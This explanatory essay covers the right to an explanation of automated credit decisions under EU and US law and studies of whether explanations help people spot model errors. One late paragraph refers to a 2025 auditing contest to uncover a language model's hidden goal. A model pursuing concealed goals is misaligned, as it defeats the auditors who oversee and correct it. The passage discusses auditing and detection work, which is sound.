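Someone who is refused a loan usually has one letter and no training in machine learning, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack were specialists with six days and about 1,300 transcripts. EU law entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and judges have begun to define what that means. Separately, researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, with mixed results.

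### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The right applies at least to decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that affect a person significantly. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A loan officer's signature on the refusal letter doesn't necessarily remove the right. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

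The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal.

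A court in Vienna had to decide what the company still owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert added that CK should get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. This comes close to giving her the model, the trace and a sample of other cases.

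The EU judges instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision meets that standard. The company also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are complicated.

A lender that sent an applicant its network's weights and every activation would therefore fail to comply, even though the record was complete. Sending the 500 paths through a model like Rotterdam's would fail for the same reason. The lender's small tree is a harder case, because the judges objected to length and obscurity, and the tree's whole rule fits in one short, clear sentence: "We refuse anyone with a missed payment, high debt or a new account."

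For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent changing their data would have changed the result. This is close to a contrastive explanation. For the applicant (0, 0, 1), the lender could write, "We would have accepted you if your account had not been new." The applicant (1, 0, 1), who has both a missed payment and a new account, needs to know that both would have to change. A lender that varied one fact at a time could truthfully tell this applicant that no single change would have helped, but that would explain almost nothing.

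A list of SHAP scores is a poor substitute because a score of 7/24 for the new account doesn't tell the applicant whether an older account would have reversed the refusal. The judgment doesn't discuss such methods, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out explaining the refusal with an imitation of the lender's model that differs from it in the applicant's case.

The Vienna court had also worried that a company could send false information if the recipient had no way to check it. Under the EU judgment, CK can see the personal data that the company holds about her, including the credit profile it produced, so a loan applicant could discover that a clerk had typed 1 for x3 by mistake. If a company's account conflicts with the profile, the company must explain the difference. But the judgment does not give the recipient a general right to enough material to verify the explanation independently.

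### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally excluded access when disclosure would endanger such a secret. The EU judges held that a member state cannot decide this in advance for all cases. A company that wants to withhold protected information must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much information the person receives.

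Suppose the lender says that competitors could exploit its definition of a new account. The authority would see the definition and might order the lender to tell the applicant that the limit is 12 months, but let it keep the rest of the scoring system confidential. The same procedure covers other applicants' data, so the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted could go to a judge, who could check the company's explanation against it without passing other people's scores to CK.

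### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

A second right covers decisions in which people and software both take part. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, as consolidated in July 2026, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. To qualify, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

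If a loan officer considers a decision tree's "refuse" output along with a phone call to the applicant, an explanation of the decision would have to cover how the officer used the output. An execution trace stops at the output, so it doesn't show this. The lender would also need to record what the officer saw and whether the officer could depart from the recommendation.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so an applicant refused by software alone would normally rely on the older right in the GDPR. For this reason, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.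 The phrase "main elements" is vague enough to allow both views until courts interpret it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a more specific duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not enough.

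The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The refused applicant (0, 0, 1) could receive a letter that gives only "age of account" as the reason, with no mention of whether the account was too old or too new, or how long to wait before applying again.

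For the applicant (1, 0, 1), the tree stops at the missed payment and never tests the new account. On a literal reading, a US lender could give "missed payment" as the only reason, because that is the only factor it considered. The EU judges suggested explaining what change would have led to acceptance, and that explanation would have to mention the new account too.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the principal reasons when a lender adds up points for several factors. One method compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. These are two baselines in the sense used for feature attributions, and they can rank the reasons differently. Suppose the pass mark is 40 and the applicant scores 30:

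| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment history | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| age of account | 10 | 18 | 16 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant is 8 points behind on the account and 4 behind on payment history, so the account comes first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 6 and 12 points respectively, so payment history comes first. Either method is acceptable under the commentary.

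In a circular reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the bureau told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with lenders who use AI and pick their reasons from the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed its interpretation, but the regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models.

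A larger change, described in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, affects proxies. A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. The change took effect in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* (2026). A lender whose test for new accounts excludes far more recent immigrants than other people must still send reasons to the applicants it rejects, but under the bureau's rule the unequal effect alone no longer violates the Act. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the rule was still pending in August, and that Illinois had passed its own standard for credit decisions with unequal effects.

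### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

A letter that meets every legal requirement can still fail to help its reader find an error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 online participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The models used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the number by which the model multiplied each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

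The participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow good predictions more closely than the others did, and people who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model priced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because extra bathrooms normally go with a larger and more expensive home.

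The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In a later experiment they told participants that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the model's workings was no longer a disadvantage. A lender could do the same simply by adding a warning to a loan officer's screen, such as "few past applicants had this combination of facts", next to the explanation or instead of it.

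Other experiments found that explanations help if they make an answer easier to check. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer about as quickly without it. This may explain some of the disagreement with the apartment study, since people can see when a route crosses a wall, but they can't tell whether a price is wrong just by checking that the model multiplied the number of bathrooms by a dollar amount correctly.

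Language models produce explanations that are easy to read and often hard to check. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model's responses. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on both right and wrong responses. They relied less on wrong responses when these cited sources or gave explanations that contradicted themselves.

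Professional knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians in the US diagnosed the causes of acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician first judged two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions. Their baseline accuracy without the model was 73.0 per cent. The researchers deliberately biased the model, for example by giving it a tendency to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. They also showed some clinicians, chosen at random, an image that highlighted the areas behind each prediction.

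| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| standard model | +2.9 points |
| standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| biased model | −11.3 points |
| biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased model could highlight areas unrelated to the lungs. A careful reader might have taken that as a warning, but most of the harm remained, and the small improvement from −11.3 to −9.1 was not statistically significant.

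These studies differ in task, explanation and type of error, so no single result answers the question. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that explanations had no significant overall effect on joint performance. We would expect an average near zero if explanations improve performance in tasks like the hard mazes and worsen it in tasks like the apartments.

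### Finding a fault that nobody has named

The participants in these experiments judged one case at a time, but an auditor often wants to know whether the model has a systematic fault. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw images with the model's labels and attribution maps, and judged whether the model was ready for customers. They relied mainly on whether the labels looked right and seldom identified a defective model from the maps.

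The labels do not help if the fault has not yet caused a visible error. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues studied models that had learned an irrelevant signal. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a small hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images for one class, and confirmed that the trained model relied on it. They also trained normal models for comparison.

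They tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, scores for how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Their tests correspond to three situations that an auditor may face:

1. The auditor knows about the signal and has images that contain it. Do the explanations point to it?
2. The auditor doesn't know about the signal and has only ordinary images. Do the faulty model's explanations look different enough from a normal model's to cause concern?
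3. The auditor has images with the signal, but the model is normal. Do the explanations raise a false alarm?

The explanations could help when the auditor knew what signal to look for and it was visible. They were ineffective when the auditor didn't know, especially if the signal was a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. Attributions also raised false alarms, marking the signal in images even when the model ignored it. To use the concept scores, the auditor must already have thought of "hospital tag" as a concept to test.

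LIME did expose the newsgroup classifier's use of words from message headers. Readers could recognise those words as a fault without looking for them, because they were visible in ordinary posts and obviously irrelevant to religion. Blur in an X-ray is neither distinct nor obviously suspicious. Similarly, someone who examines a lender's model is likely to notice an odd column called "file number", but could easily overlook account age as a proxy for nationality, because it seems a sensible thing for a lender to ask about.

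The 2025 contest to find a language model's hidden goal is closer to a professional audit than any of these studies. Its successful teams could also search the training data, whereas people testing the dog-breed classifier saw only images, labels and attribution maps. An auditor with wider access may therefore do much better than the participants in these studies.

### When the explainer and the reader have opposed interests

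In most of these experiments, the researchers who supplied the explanation had no reason to hide anything, but a lender facing a complaint does. This difference is central to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), in which Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. Most situations in which the law requires an explanation are adversarial, because the recipient may use it to challenge the provider.

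They argue that a complex model's decision has many possible explanations, since different methods and settings produce different ones, and that there is no agreed standard for which is correct. They conclude that the provider, which chooses the model, method and settings, can choose the explanation that serves it best, and that a court would struggle to prove the choice was wrong.

A lender can do this without lying. The applicant (1, 0, 1) has two minimal sufficient reasons for refusal, the missed payment and the new account. If the lender fears that its test for new accounts discriminates against recent immigrants, it can mention only the missed payment. That reason is true of the model and guarantees the refusal, but it hides the rule that a regulator would most want to know about. If the lender uses attributions, it has even more choice, because it can also choose the baseline.

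Bordt and colleagues add that a regulator needs access to the model and the data to check an explanation. With that access, the regulator can test the model for discrimination directly, which makes the explanation largely unnecessary. They conclude that lawmakers should first decide what they want an explanation to achieve, because other means would often achieve it better.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept much of this argument. It doesn't apply to debugging, because an engineer gains nothing from a flattering explanation that leaves the fault in place. Explanations can also help people contest decisions despite the conflict of interest. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations for three purposes, none of which requires a full account of the model: to understand a decision, to challenge it, and to learn what to change before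 trying again.

The reply is strongest when the reader knows facts that the lender doesn't. If the letter gives a new account as the reason for refusal and the applicant has held the account for ten years, the applicant can prove the mistake with a bank statement, whatever the lender's motives. A written reason also commits the lender to a claim that others can refute. For example, a charity could find someone with a new account who got a loan. The reply is much weaker for discrimination, because no single applicant can see how the lender treats the others, and no one can refute a reason that is true but incomplete.

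The law can reduce the lender's freedom by specifying the form of the explanation. If a regulation required every minimal contrastive explanation, the lender would have to tell the applicant (1, 0, 1) about both facts and would have no choice of baseline. That would work for three features, but for a forest with hundreds, the list could be too long to count as concise under the EU judgment, and solvers could take too long to complete it.

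### What the applicant, the regulator and the engineer can use

The refused applicant can use a short statement of which facts led to the decision and what would have changed it, with enough detail to check against their own papers. An example is "Your account was 2 months old, and we would have accepted you at 12 months." The decision path is unsuitable because two of its three tests are irrelevant to this refusal. The applicant should also receive the data as the lender entered them, since clerical errors are the faults they can most easily find. They can't tell from the letter whether the rule is fair to other people.

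A regulator can treat the letter as a claim and test it. With the logged input and the right version of the model, an investigator can set x3 to 0 and see whether the refusal becomes an acceptance. The investigator can then look for grounds for refusal that the letter left out, such as a new account that would have been enough by itself, and compare refusal rates between groups. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need for their tasks, so a lender's claim to secrecy should not stop them from getting the model. A full trace helps the regulator locate a discrepancy, but a trace chosen and annotated by the lender is another claim that the regulator has to test.

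The engineer can use the widest range of explanations, including raw traces, attributions and circuits that would be useless in a letter, because she can change the model, run it again and easily discard a bad lead. Her main risk is a fault she has not thought of, which the tools in the 2022 study often failed to reveal. She can measure that risk by applying the study's method to her own model. She would train a version with a known irrelevant signal, such as a file number that always ends in 7 for refused applicants, and give the explanations to a colleague who does not know about the signal. If the colleague cannot find it, a report of no faults in the real model is weak evidence that there are none.
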